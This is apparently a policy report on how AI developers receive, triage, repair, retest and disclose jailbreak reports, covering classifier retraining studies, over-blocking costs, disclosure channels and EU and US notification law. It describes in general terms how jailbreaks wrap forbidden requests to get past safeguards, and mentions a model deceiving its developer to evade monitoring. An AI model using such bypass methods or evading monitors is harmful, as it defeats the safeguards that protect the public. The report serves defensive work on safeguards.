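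Hiring a firm also lets more people read the reports, and the HackerOne employee who stole reports was doing this job. A sensible arrangement is to black out dangerous passages before the firm checks that reports are complete, asks for missing details and spots duplicates. The developer's own vetted specialists would handle anything involving weapons.

Automation seems an obvious way to handle the large number of reports that AI helped to create. HackerOne (2026) announced in July that it would test Claude Mythos 5 at confirming and prioritising findings. Results from curl suggest that AI may be better at confirming findings than at prioritising them. Of the 45 vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner claimed, the maintainers accepted 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed 4. The scanner had therefore found 41 real problems, but it greatly overstated how serious most of them were. Part of the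 disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

An AI judge might also mishandle reports of bypasses. They contain text meant to make a model misbehave, and the judge might obey it. Its own safeguards might also make it refuse to read a report about nerve agents, the kind the developer most needs to see. An AI judge should therefore have no power to close a report and no access to the rest of the store.

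#### The report that the filter throws away

Suppose the developer with 180 reports a week installs a filter that discards 90% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. The analysts' load drops from 222 hours to 63, but the filter also discards about 16 valid reports a year. If three of the year's valid reports are emergencies, the filter has a 14% chance of discarding at least one of them (1 − 0.95³), assuming its mistakes are independent. The real risk may be higher, because a filter trained on old kinds of bypass is likely to make more mistakes on new ones.

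Spot checks would miss most of the reports that the filter wrongly discards. If analysts read a random 20 of the 157 discarded reports each week, they will learn roughly how often the filter errs, but any particular lost report has only a 13% chance of being read. It would be better for someone to spend five minutes on every discarded report, asking only whether it would be an emergency if true. That takes 13 hours a week and brings the total to 76, well within the 120 available. Analysts would then use the filter only to choose which reports to read first, and would decide for themselves which ones to close.

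A filter that rejects AI-written text would be especially dangerous. In May 2025, Stenberg said that curl had seen no valid reports made with AI help, so such a filter would have looked harmless. By the time the bounty ended, he knew of more than a hundred good ones, according to a Swedish news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The 15 September report of a serious flaw came from OSS Scanner, and a filter based on curl's experience in 2025 would probably have rejected it.

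### Cover at night

The day-and-night monitoring that Anthropic promised after the Fable 5 suspension shortens the time before somebody first reads a report, which matters most when a jailbreak is already spreading, but it doesn't address the backlog. It is also expensive, because a week has 168 hours and, at 30 hours per analyst, a developer needs six people to keep one on duty at all times, before allowing for holidays. The four analysts in the example couldn't do this even if they dropped all their other work. They could instead take turns being on call only for reports that claim to involve weapons or a jailbreak in active use.

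Anthropic also says it will start putting preliminary defences in place against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An analyst who reads reports at night will therefore save very little time unless they can wake the specialist who confirms a report's severity.

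## How is a bypass fixed, and what does the fix cost?

Once a specialist has confirmed a bypass, the developer can suspend the accounts of people using it, switch off a feature, change the system prompt, train a classifier to block the bypass, or retrain or withdraw the model. The quick repairs mostly leave the weakness in the model, so a serious bypass may need one repair immediately and another over the following weeks. Nearly every repair also blocks some harmless uses.

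### The available repairs

The table's times for accounts, features and prompts are estimates for a company that has prepared. Its times for classifiers and withdrawal come from published cases.

| Repair | Who should be able to order it | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The analyst on call | Minutes | Everyone else who knows the bypass, and the same person on a new account |
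| Switch off a feature | The product's owner | Minutes, if a switch exists | The same bypass through other features |
| Change the system prompt | The product's owner, after a short test | Hours | Probably most of the weakness |
| Add or retrain a classifier | The head of safeguards, together with someone who answers for customers | 16 hours to several weeks | Variants that the classifier doesn't recognise |
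| Retrain the model | The model's owner | Longer, with few published figures | Other attacks, and older versions still in use |
| Withdraw the model | The model's owner, reachable at night | Hours | Nothing while it lasts, but every user loses the model |

Withdrawal is the last option because of its cost, though it can be quick. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within five hours of the government's letter.

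Suspending accounts works best against people who are still developing a bypass, because their failed attempts make them easier to detect. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for such attempts. Suspension is much less effective against someone who got a finished prompt from a friend and needs to use it only once.

Anyone on the product team can change the system prompt within a few hours, but the change may not stop a bypass. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a test on Gemma-9B, a small Google model, in which three kinds of attack succeeded every time, with or without a safety prompt. A small trained add-on to the model cut their success rate to zero. The test covered only one model, and a prompt may do better elsewhere, but a developer shouldn't tell a reporter that a bypass is fixed just because it has added a safety instruction to the prompt.

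Retraining is meant to repair the model itself. A jailbreak usually wraps a forbidden request in a distracting framing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on pairs, each with a plain harmful request and a wrapped version of it. The model already refuses the plain request, and the training pushes it to give the same refusal to the wrapped one. Training on a single reported prompt is riskier. *Patcher* (2026), which deals with models sabotaged with a secret trigger, warns that such training often suppresses the reported symptom but leaves the trigger working in other contexts. This is only an analogy, because ordinary jailbreaks have no planted trigger, but it is a good reason to train on more than one example.

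#### What a deployer can repair

The bank can close a customer's account, switch off its chatbot's features, rewrite its system prompt and put its own filter around the model. It can't retrain a model that the developer hosts, and its repairs protect only its own customers.

Even a company outside the technology industry can realistically run its own filter. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose Australian subsidiary has a customer service chatbot, on a small classifier that inspects messages before the model sees them. They also tested LlamaGuard, a widely used ready-made filter. It caught 72% of a hundred harmful requests when they were plainly worded, but only 12% to 50% when they were disguised, depending on which of three disguises was used. A deployer that buys a filter after receiving a report therefore needs to check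 whether it stops the reported bypass.

#### When the weights are public

If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw it or close users' accounts. It can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and people who kept the old one can remove any filter that came with it. A repair can therefore reach everybody only if the developer makes it before release. Reports received after release mainly help the developer with its next model. They also help deployers who run the current one, who have more options than the bank because they hold the weights and can retrain or alter the model themselves.

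### Do reports lead to repairs?

In 2025, CAISI and AISI tested systems for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) confirms that the company fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The post also corrects CyberScoop's account, saying that CAISI's testers, not OpenAI's engineers, at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST, which houses CAISI, refers readers to OpenAI's post and does not dispute this.

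Those flaws were partly conventional software faults, so AISI's work on biological misuse is better evidence about jailbreaks. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted a dozen or more reports, and the repairs that followed included closing gaps that let content in or out without a moderation check. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to strengthen its monitoring and measure the improvement.

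According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) distinguishes between patching a weakness and redesigning the system. Anthropic patched some weaknesses in its early classifiers individually. After testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its standard detection, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. When it published the post, Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, which the testers had generated with an automated system, to improve its defences.

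The companies wrote these accounts themselves and included few measurements from before and after the repairs. AISI endorsed the accounts and said that its work had depended on non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The testers were also in touch with the engineers weekly, and sometimes daily. An outsider who fills in a form has no such access or regular contact, and neither company seems to have published how often an outsider's report leads to a repair.

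### What the Fable 5 classifier cost

Anthropic trained the new Fable 5 classifier in at most 18 days, the time between the government issuing its order and withdrawing it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure is for the specific technique in one report. Anthropic didn't publish a test on variants, so a reader can't tell whether a reworded version would succeed 1% of the time or 50%. It also didn't say how many attempts it made or how much they differed. An attacker who knows that a technique is blocked will change it, so the success rate for variants would be more useful.

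The fix caused more false alarms in everyday coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about over-blocking at the first release. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, but someone who chose Fable 5 for a hard programming problem gets a weaker model partway through.

Anthropic hasn't published the new classifier's false-alarm rate, but even a small increase matters. Suppose a million coding requests arrive in a day, and 100 of them use the reported technique, which the old classifier missed. The new classifier stops 99 of these but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests. That is about 5,000 requests, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops. If the attacks would have helped someone shut down a power grid, stopping them justifies that many false alarms. But Anthropic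 says the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do, so the main benefits of the fix were a more cautious boundary and making the model available again.

#### Narrowing the block later

A developer can block broadly first and reduce the false alarms afterwards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, blocking almost every biology query at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

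Anthropic spent several weeks on the revision. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model. Questions about lab results and symptoms should now mostly get through, but professional work in virology or drug development still doesn't.

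The 85% figure doesn't measure whether more harmful requests also get through, since "generally" is vague. It also concerns biology, and Anthropic has given no comparable figure for the coding requests that the July classifier blocks. Whoever orders an emergency block should set a date for reviewing it. Otherwise the block may stay for years, since nobody gets into trouble for leaving a safeguard too strict.

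### Can a jailbreak be fixed quickly?

Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Anthropic, report the best-known test of such methods in *Rapid Response*.

The researchers tested defences against six known jailbreak strategies on three language models, each with a classifier checking its inputs. Each defence received one or more successful examples of each strategy. Another model then wrote a thousand imitations per strategy, aimed at different forbidden requests, and the defence was adapted using these. The researchers tested the adapted defence on new attacks of the same kind and on variants not included in the examples, and counted how often the system refused ordinary questions.

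Retraining the classifier worked best of the five methods. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, with only a small rise in refusals of harmless questions. Averaged across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier was retrained without the imitations, and about 1.3% of the time when it was retrained with all of them.

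A cheaper method, in which a model wrote text patterns to filter out the attacks, did nearly as well on similar attacks but clearly worse on variants. A developer that retested only the reported technique could easily have chosen the cheaper method.

The experiment was easier than real use in some ways. The harmless questions came from a collection of ordinary chats that researchers had already filtered for inappropriate content, so it contained few of the borderline requests that cause most false alarms. Some of the classifier's training data came from the same collection. The attackers followed fixed strategies, whereas real ones adapt once they learn how the defence works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the developer repairs the safeguard only after someone has got the answer. They suggest bug bounties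 as one way to learn of a jailbreak before criminals use it.

#### Newer tests

Later work by Yang and colleagues is closer to real use. In their tests, a classifier that detects unusual inputs and trains itself on them needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been updating a commercial classifier since April 2026. The security company Sangfor sells the classifier and employs two of the researchers. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. The system then generates training data, checks it and retrains the classifier. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, whereas Sangfor's staff had needed 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack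 in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

The repair sometimes reduced false alarms. The old classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless requests that used a role-play format. After training on both harmful and harmless examples in that format, the classifier wrongly flagged under 2%. A developer that trains only on attacks is likely to teach its classifier to block the format itself.

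Ming and colleagues also tested the self-training classifier from *AdaptiveGuard*. It never adapted to two of their six threats because the requests looked ordinary and its detector did not flag them. Sangfor has an interest in outperforming a rival method, but the result is a good argument for human reporters, who can notice a harmful answer to an ordinary-looking question. Sangfor's own system handles only single exchanges, so its speed may not carry over to jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation. In November 2026, *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still described current defences as largely static. Its system, which updates itself with new attacks collected from the internet, detected 93.1% of attacks at the input across more than ten kinds of jailbreak.

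A developer that can train a classifier can often block a particular jailbreak technique within days or weeks, though Google is right that nobody knows how to make a model that can't be jailbroken. Anthropic also acknowledges that some jailbreaks may exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

### Retesting

Staff should first run the original prompt again, on the system that customers use and with the same settings. The number of tries they need depends on what they want to show. If the student's paragraph worked 30% of the time before the repair and the repair changed nothing, ten tries would all fail only about 3% of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore decent evidence that the repair had some effect. Showing that the paragraph has almost stopped working takes hundreds of tries.

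Staff then need to test the fix against variants of the original attack. *P2Patch* (2026) describes 101 attempts at automated repair of ordinary software, 99 of which were tested with a fresh attack. In 41 cases, the repair had blocked the original attack but the attacker found another way to exploit the same flaw. Staff can produce variants by rewording the prompt, translating it or changing its spelling, and the reporter may remember versions that nearly worked. The reporter should also be able to attack the repaired system, as AISI did repeatedly with OpenAI's prototypes.

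When testing a fix, a busy team is most likely to skip the harmless requests. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested repairs that steer a model's internal calculations towards refusal. For each harmful prompt that had worked, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the original and five that used the same alarming words innocently.

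| Model and repair | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless neighbours answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 18% → 88% | 99% → 87% |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% |

AST made Gemma refuse most of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but a test using only harmful prompts would rate it as equal to the other Gemma repair. A standard knowledge test can miss the damage too. CAST lowered Llama's score on one by only 0.07 percentage points. These results come from one family of repairs on small open models and may not carry over to classifiers, but Canesse and colleagues' test would be easy to copy. After repairing a bypass about poisons, a developer could ask the model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and see whether it still answers.

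Finally, staff should add the prompt, some variants and the harmless neighbours to a regression set, the tests they rerun before releasing a new model, loosening a filter or changing a system prompt. They should keep some of the variants out of all training, because a classifier trained on every test can pass by recognising them. The set contains working attacks on older systems, so it needs the same protection as the reports.

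Sangfor's release rule includes such a check. A new version of its classifier has to score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, and can't lose more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Sangfor compares each version with the one before it, so a classifier could lose 4 points at every release and be 24 points worse after six releases without breaking the rule. The published scores don't show this decline, but a developer can prevent it by comparing each new version with the best score of any earlier version.

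## Who else must be told about a bypass?

A prompt that bypasses one developer's safeguards may still work on a competitor's model after the first developer has repaired and retested its own. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws transferable and write that a flaw in one system is often present in another. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Appel attributes this to developers training on similar data and using similar architectures.

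Neither account gives a rate, and a jailbreak that transfers to one rival may fail on the next. Another company's classifier can still block a prompt that gets past a model's trained refusals. But the developer that received the report can't easily check whether the jailbreak works on a rival's product, because testing it with a request for nerve agents would break the rival's terms of use. The developer usually has to tell the rival and let it run the test.

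Deployers also have an interest in hearing about a bypass, because they rely on the developer to repair the model and can't prepare for a problem they don't know about. Governments want to know about bypasses that help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and some can test whether other models share the weakness. Since the Fable 5 affair, in which the White House heard of a bypass from Amazon's chief executive, developers also have a selfish reason to agree in advance on how to tell governments about bypasses.

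### One jailbreak, three developers

Suppose the student's universal paragraph works on models from three fictional developers. Alder supplies the bank's model, Birch hosts a competing one, and Cedar lets anyone download its model. The student knows only that the paragraph works on Alder's model, and reports it to Alder on a Monday morning. By that afternoon, Alder has reproduced the bypass and a specialist has confirmed that it extracts useful advice on nerve agents.

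A sensible order would be:

| When | Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Alder | The prompt, a redacted transcript and the number of tries |
| Monday evening | Birch and Cedar, at the same time | The prompt, Alder's severity grade and the proposed embargo, sent to a named contact |
| Monday evening | The government's AI testing body | The severity and the models that may be affected, plus the prompt if it agrees to test them |
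| Within the week | Deployers who can do something about it | What to filter or switch off, without the prompt |
| After the repairs, or on day 45 | The public | That the bypass existed, how serious it was and how long the repairs took |

The nerve agent answers stay with Alder's specialists, and Birch and Cedar can produce their own if they have to.

Birch and Cedar should hear about the bypass at the same time, because a developer that learns a week late is exposed for that week and may conclude that its competitors arranged the delay. They should also hear before Alder finishes its repair. Alder can switch on the repair on Wednesday without revealing the method to people who might try it on Birch, because outsiders can't see its classifier. In ordinary software, by contrast, attackers can compare a patched program with the old one and work out the flaw.

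Deployers are told later because there are so many of them. If each organisation that holds the prompt has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, and the chances are independent, four organisations have about an 8% chance of a leak between them (1 − 0.98⁴). With another 200 deployers, a leak is almost certain. The 2% is invented, but at any plausible figure, deployers should be told what to do without being told how the jailbreak works. A deployer that runs Cedar's model on its own machines may need more detail, because nobody else can repair its copy.

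The 45 days in the table is the interval CERT/CC allowed for "Time Bandit". The embargo should end early if the prompt turns up on a forum or there is evidence in the logs that criminals are using it, since secrecy then protects only the developers' reputations. If Birch needs longer, it should have to give its reasons to someone independent. Cedar's case is harder, because old copies of its model will stay vulnerable for as long as people keep them. Only the general description can therefore be released on day 45, and the exact prompt should stay private.

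The example doesn't say who would tell Alder's competitors about the weakness. Alder may not want them to know, and if the student had signed a bounty's NDA, the student might not be free to tell them.

### The routes that exist

#### CERT/CC

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that handled "Time Bandit", is the best established route for a stranger. It takes reports through a platform called VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review AI reports with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team. If they think a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. CERT/CC can also check whether a problem found in one model affects other vendors. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, points out that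 the person reporting the problem isn't checking every other vendor for it.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can't make a developer reply or repair anything. Its reviewers are security experts, so a report about nerve agents would still need a chemist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers knew even less about such coordinators than software security experts did.

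#### The Frontier Model Forum

Large developers can tell each other about a bypass privately. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* names jailbreaks as an example of a weakness, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member that receives a jailbreak may use it only for stated safety purposes, such as improving its safeguards or tests, which should reassure a company that is about to show a competitor how its product fails.

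Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has improved members' safeguards, but it doesn't appear to have published how many jailbreaks they shared or how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask it to publish how much members use the information-sharing channel. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full information-sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

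Sharing is voluntary, and the student can't submit a report to the Forum. The list of members doesn't include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. If Alder and Birch were members and Cedar wasn't, Cedar might not hear about the bypass. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients. Longpre and several of the same collaborators released it on 1 July 2026, after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. They found that the systems had little in common. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little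 evidence that developers passed reports to competitors. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw, though recipients said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't take the report. Otherwise the reporter fills in six required fields and up to about thirty in all. The site suggests recipients based on the affected models, and the reporter chooses among them. The finished report is machine-readable, so recipients can import it directly into their tracking systems.

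Using FLARE-AI to send one report to several organisations could save a reporter a great deal of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But at its release FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and the researchers had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A reporter who selects every suggested recipient may also send a working weapons jailbreak to organisations that have no use for it.

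Two other channels have similar names but different purposes. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a US clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of software vulnerabilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a proposed confidential exchange for security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The exchange might cover a jailbroken agent, but probably not a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

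### A centre for the whole industry

FLARE-AI grew out of a broader plan proposed in 2025 by 34 researchers, including Longpre and Appel. They called for three changes. First, reporters would use a standard flaw report listing the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks and, for a model's answers, how often the bad answer appears. Second, developers would accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, promise not to sue people who follow the rules, and let reporters stay anonymous while discussing the repair. Third, a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the publication date and handle requests to extend it.

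FLARE-AI provides the report and handles some of the delivery, but it doesn't act as a coordinating centre, because the reporter still decides who hears about the flaw and nobody sets an embargo.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would grade each report and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would hold shared datasets that developers could use to train classifiers, and pay reporters from a fund that the developers financed. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

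Longpre and Appel want anonymous reporting, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to check the identity of everyone who submits. Each approach makes sense at a different stage. A centre loses nothing by reading an anonymous report of a jailbreak that already exists, but it needs to know who someone is before it pays them or tells them which other models are vulnerable.

#### One store of dangerous methods

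A clearing house that graded every serious jailbreak would hold working attacks on all the leading models, many of them not yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place creates a target, and FLARE-AI avoids most of the danger by not storing reports. That works for a service that only routes reports, but not for one that grades them, because its specialists have to read the prompt and the answers. The shared training datasets would be even more valuable to an attacker. The HackerOne employee who stole reports worked for this kind of intermediary.

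The centre could reduce the risk by keeping a permanent index of dates, models and grades but deleting each prompt once the affected developers confirm they have it. It could then no longer check whether an old jailbreak works on a new model, but the developers can do that from their own regression sets. Leaving reports with each developer instead would still be risky, because it spreads the same material over more stores, some of them probably less secure.

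#### Cost

Round-the-clock cover takes about six people, so six developers working separately would need about 36, while one shared centre could do the first reading of reports with about six. The actual saving would be less than that difference, because every developer would still need somebody awake who could order a repair, and the centre would need its own specialists in chemistry, biology and hacking.

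Money from the developers would also make the centre depend on the companies it grades. A fixed annual contribution would be safer than voluntary funding because a company couldn't withdraw it over a grade it disliked. Longpre and colleagues add that large organisations can more easily connect their systems to machine-readable reports, so smaller developers might benefit less from the arrangement.

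#### Developers can ignore it

CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow software company only by publishing the vulnerability. Publishing a biology jailbreak would be too dangerous, but a centre could publish each developer's average repair time, or report afterwards that a developer left a critical jailbreak open for three months. That would embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but would probably have little effect on others.

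This is the strongest objection, because a centre that only cooperative companies listen to mainly helps the models that are already best defended. It justifies keeping the centre's ambitions modest at first, but not abandoning the idea. Even a company that ignores the centre can't later claim that nobody told it. A sensible start would be a small service that confirms receipt, tells the affected developers and keeps the embargo date. It could use CERT/CC's existing systems and FLARE-AI's form. Grading and shared datasets can wait until the service has shown that it can keep reports confidential.

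### Does the law require notification?

A developer that repairs a reported jailbreak before anyone exploits it will usually have no duty to tell an authority, because the laws mainly require notice of actual harm or malicious use.

| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from | Does a reported bypass trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 | No, unless it has led to serious harm |
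| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | August 2025, for signatories | Not as an incident; possibly through an updated risk report |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident in a product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | 11 September 2026 | Not without malicious use; unclear whether a jailbreak counts at all |
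| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 | No, with one narrow exception |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 | No, with the same exception |

#### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly the most capable models) to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Indirect results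 count, so the duty can still apply when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. But one of these results must have occurred, so receiving a prompt that bypasses a safeguard doesn't trigger the duty on its own.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, stresses that signatories have to put tracking and staff in place in advance and maintain them for the model's whole life. Under the code, signatories should also update the risk report they give the AI Office if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. An unrepaired universal jailbreak for nerve agents might well do that, so the AI Office would learn of it before anyone was hurt. It is unclear how serious a bypass must be to require an update.

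The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, so the bank has no duties under it. Those providers do have to consider the systems that others build around the model, because these can affect whether safeguards work.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines, and it is the least clear about when it applies. It covers "products with digital elements", which include software that a company sells in the EU and the remote services that software needs to function. A chatbot inside a phone app may qualify, while one that exists only as a website probably doesn't. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Prompt injection that hijacks a customer's assistant fits this definition fairly well. A person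 who jailbreaks a model through their own account is harder to classify, because the developer allowed them to use the system but not to jailbreak it. A developer should get a lawyer's answer on this before a report arrives, since the 24-hour deadline is too short to get one afterwards.

#### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. None of these definitions covers a jailbreak that a researcher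 reports and nobody else has used.

The exception is the fourth kind, which doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model has to do the deceiving, so a user tricking a model doesn't qualify. But a report might describe an agent that, once jailbroken, began hiding its actions from the developer's monitoring. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, and it is unclear whether that exclusion covers an outsider's test.

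It is also unclear from the text how much harm the third kind requires. If someone uses a jailbroken model to make a weapon meant to kill hundreds of people and kills one, the risk has partly come about, which may or may not be enough. A developer unsure whether such a case counts would be wise to report it before the deadline.

New York came close to a broader rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes earlier wording that covered events merely suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, which a universal weapons jailbreak arguably does. The legislature replaced that wording with California's definition in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The broader rule would have told officials about dangerous weaknesses earlier, but it might also have covered every serious jailbreak AISI reports and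 discouraged developers from looking for more. Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that near misses should be shared voluntarily, because broad duties make important reports harder to notice. Its members would have to file those reports, but its concern about volume is fair.

The states still start the reporting period at different points. If an analyst discovers on a Friday evening that a jailbreak is linked to a mass poisoning, the developer must tell New York by Monday evening but has another 12 days to tell California. If more deaths are imminent, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. In California they use the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which is for critical safety incidents and so wouldn't suit the student's unexploited paragraph.

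### Is it safer not to know?

A logged report proves that the developer knew about the jailbreak. If someone later uses it to hurt people, the victims' lawyers will ask for the log, and an entry marked "critical" five months before the attack would be hard to explain. This may tempt a developer not to log reports, as legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024.

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Proving that the company knew of the risk helps but isn't essential, because courts also consider what a reasonable company would have known. A developer can hardly argue that jailbreaks were unforeseeable when AISI has found one in every system it tested. Because the person who reported the jailbreak has a copy of the email, and the company's automated reply shows when it arrived, a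 company that never read the report looks worse in court than one that read it and misjudged it.

Ignoring a jailbreak report may still reduce a company's legal risk in some cases. An unread email is weaker evidence of severity than a specialist's internal note, and nobody may ever connect the harm to the jailbreak. A company that thinks only about its next lawsuit might take that chance. But ignoring the report leaves the jailbreak open for longer, which raises the chance of harm the company could be sued over. The company also gives up its best defence, that it acted reasonably once it knew. No court seems to have ruled on an ignored jailbreak report, so the size of either effect is a guess.

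The new state laws give frontier developers a reason to read the reports they receive. Both laws forbid these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that publicly praises its safeguards while a confirmed weapons jailbreak remains unfixed may break this rule. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but a company that never opened its reports would struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act gives victims no right to sue under it, so they would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

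#### What a record of decisions changes

A record of decisions shows what the company did about a warning, as well as the fact that it received one, which is all a bare log shows. Alder's file might show that an analyst reproduced the jailbreak on Monday afternoon, and that the head of safeguards ordered a temporary block that evening and Birch and Cedar had the prompt by then. If the company delayed a full repair, the file would give the reason, the senior person who accepted the risk, and a date for review. Such a file doesn't prove that the decision was right, but a company can take reasonable care and still make a wrong decision.

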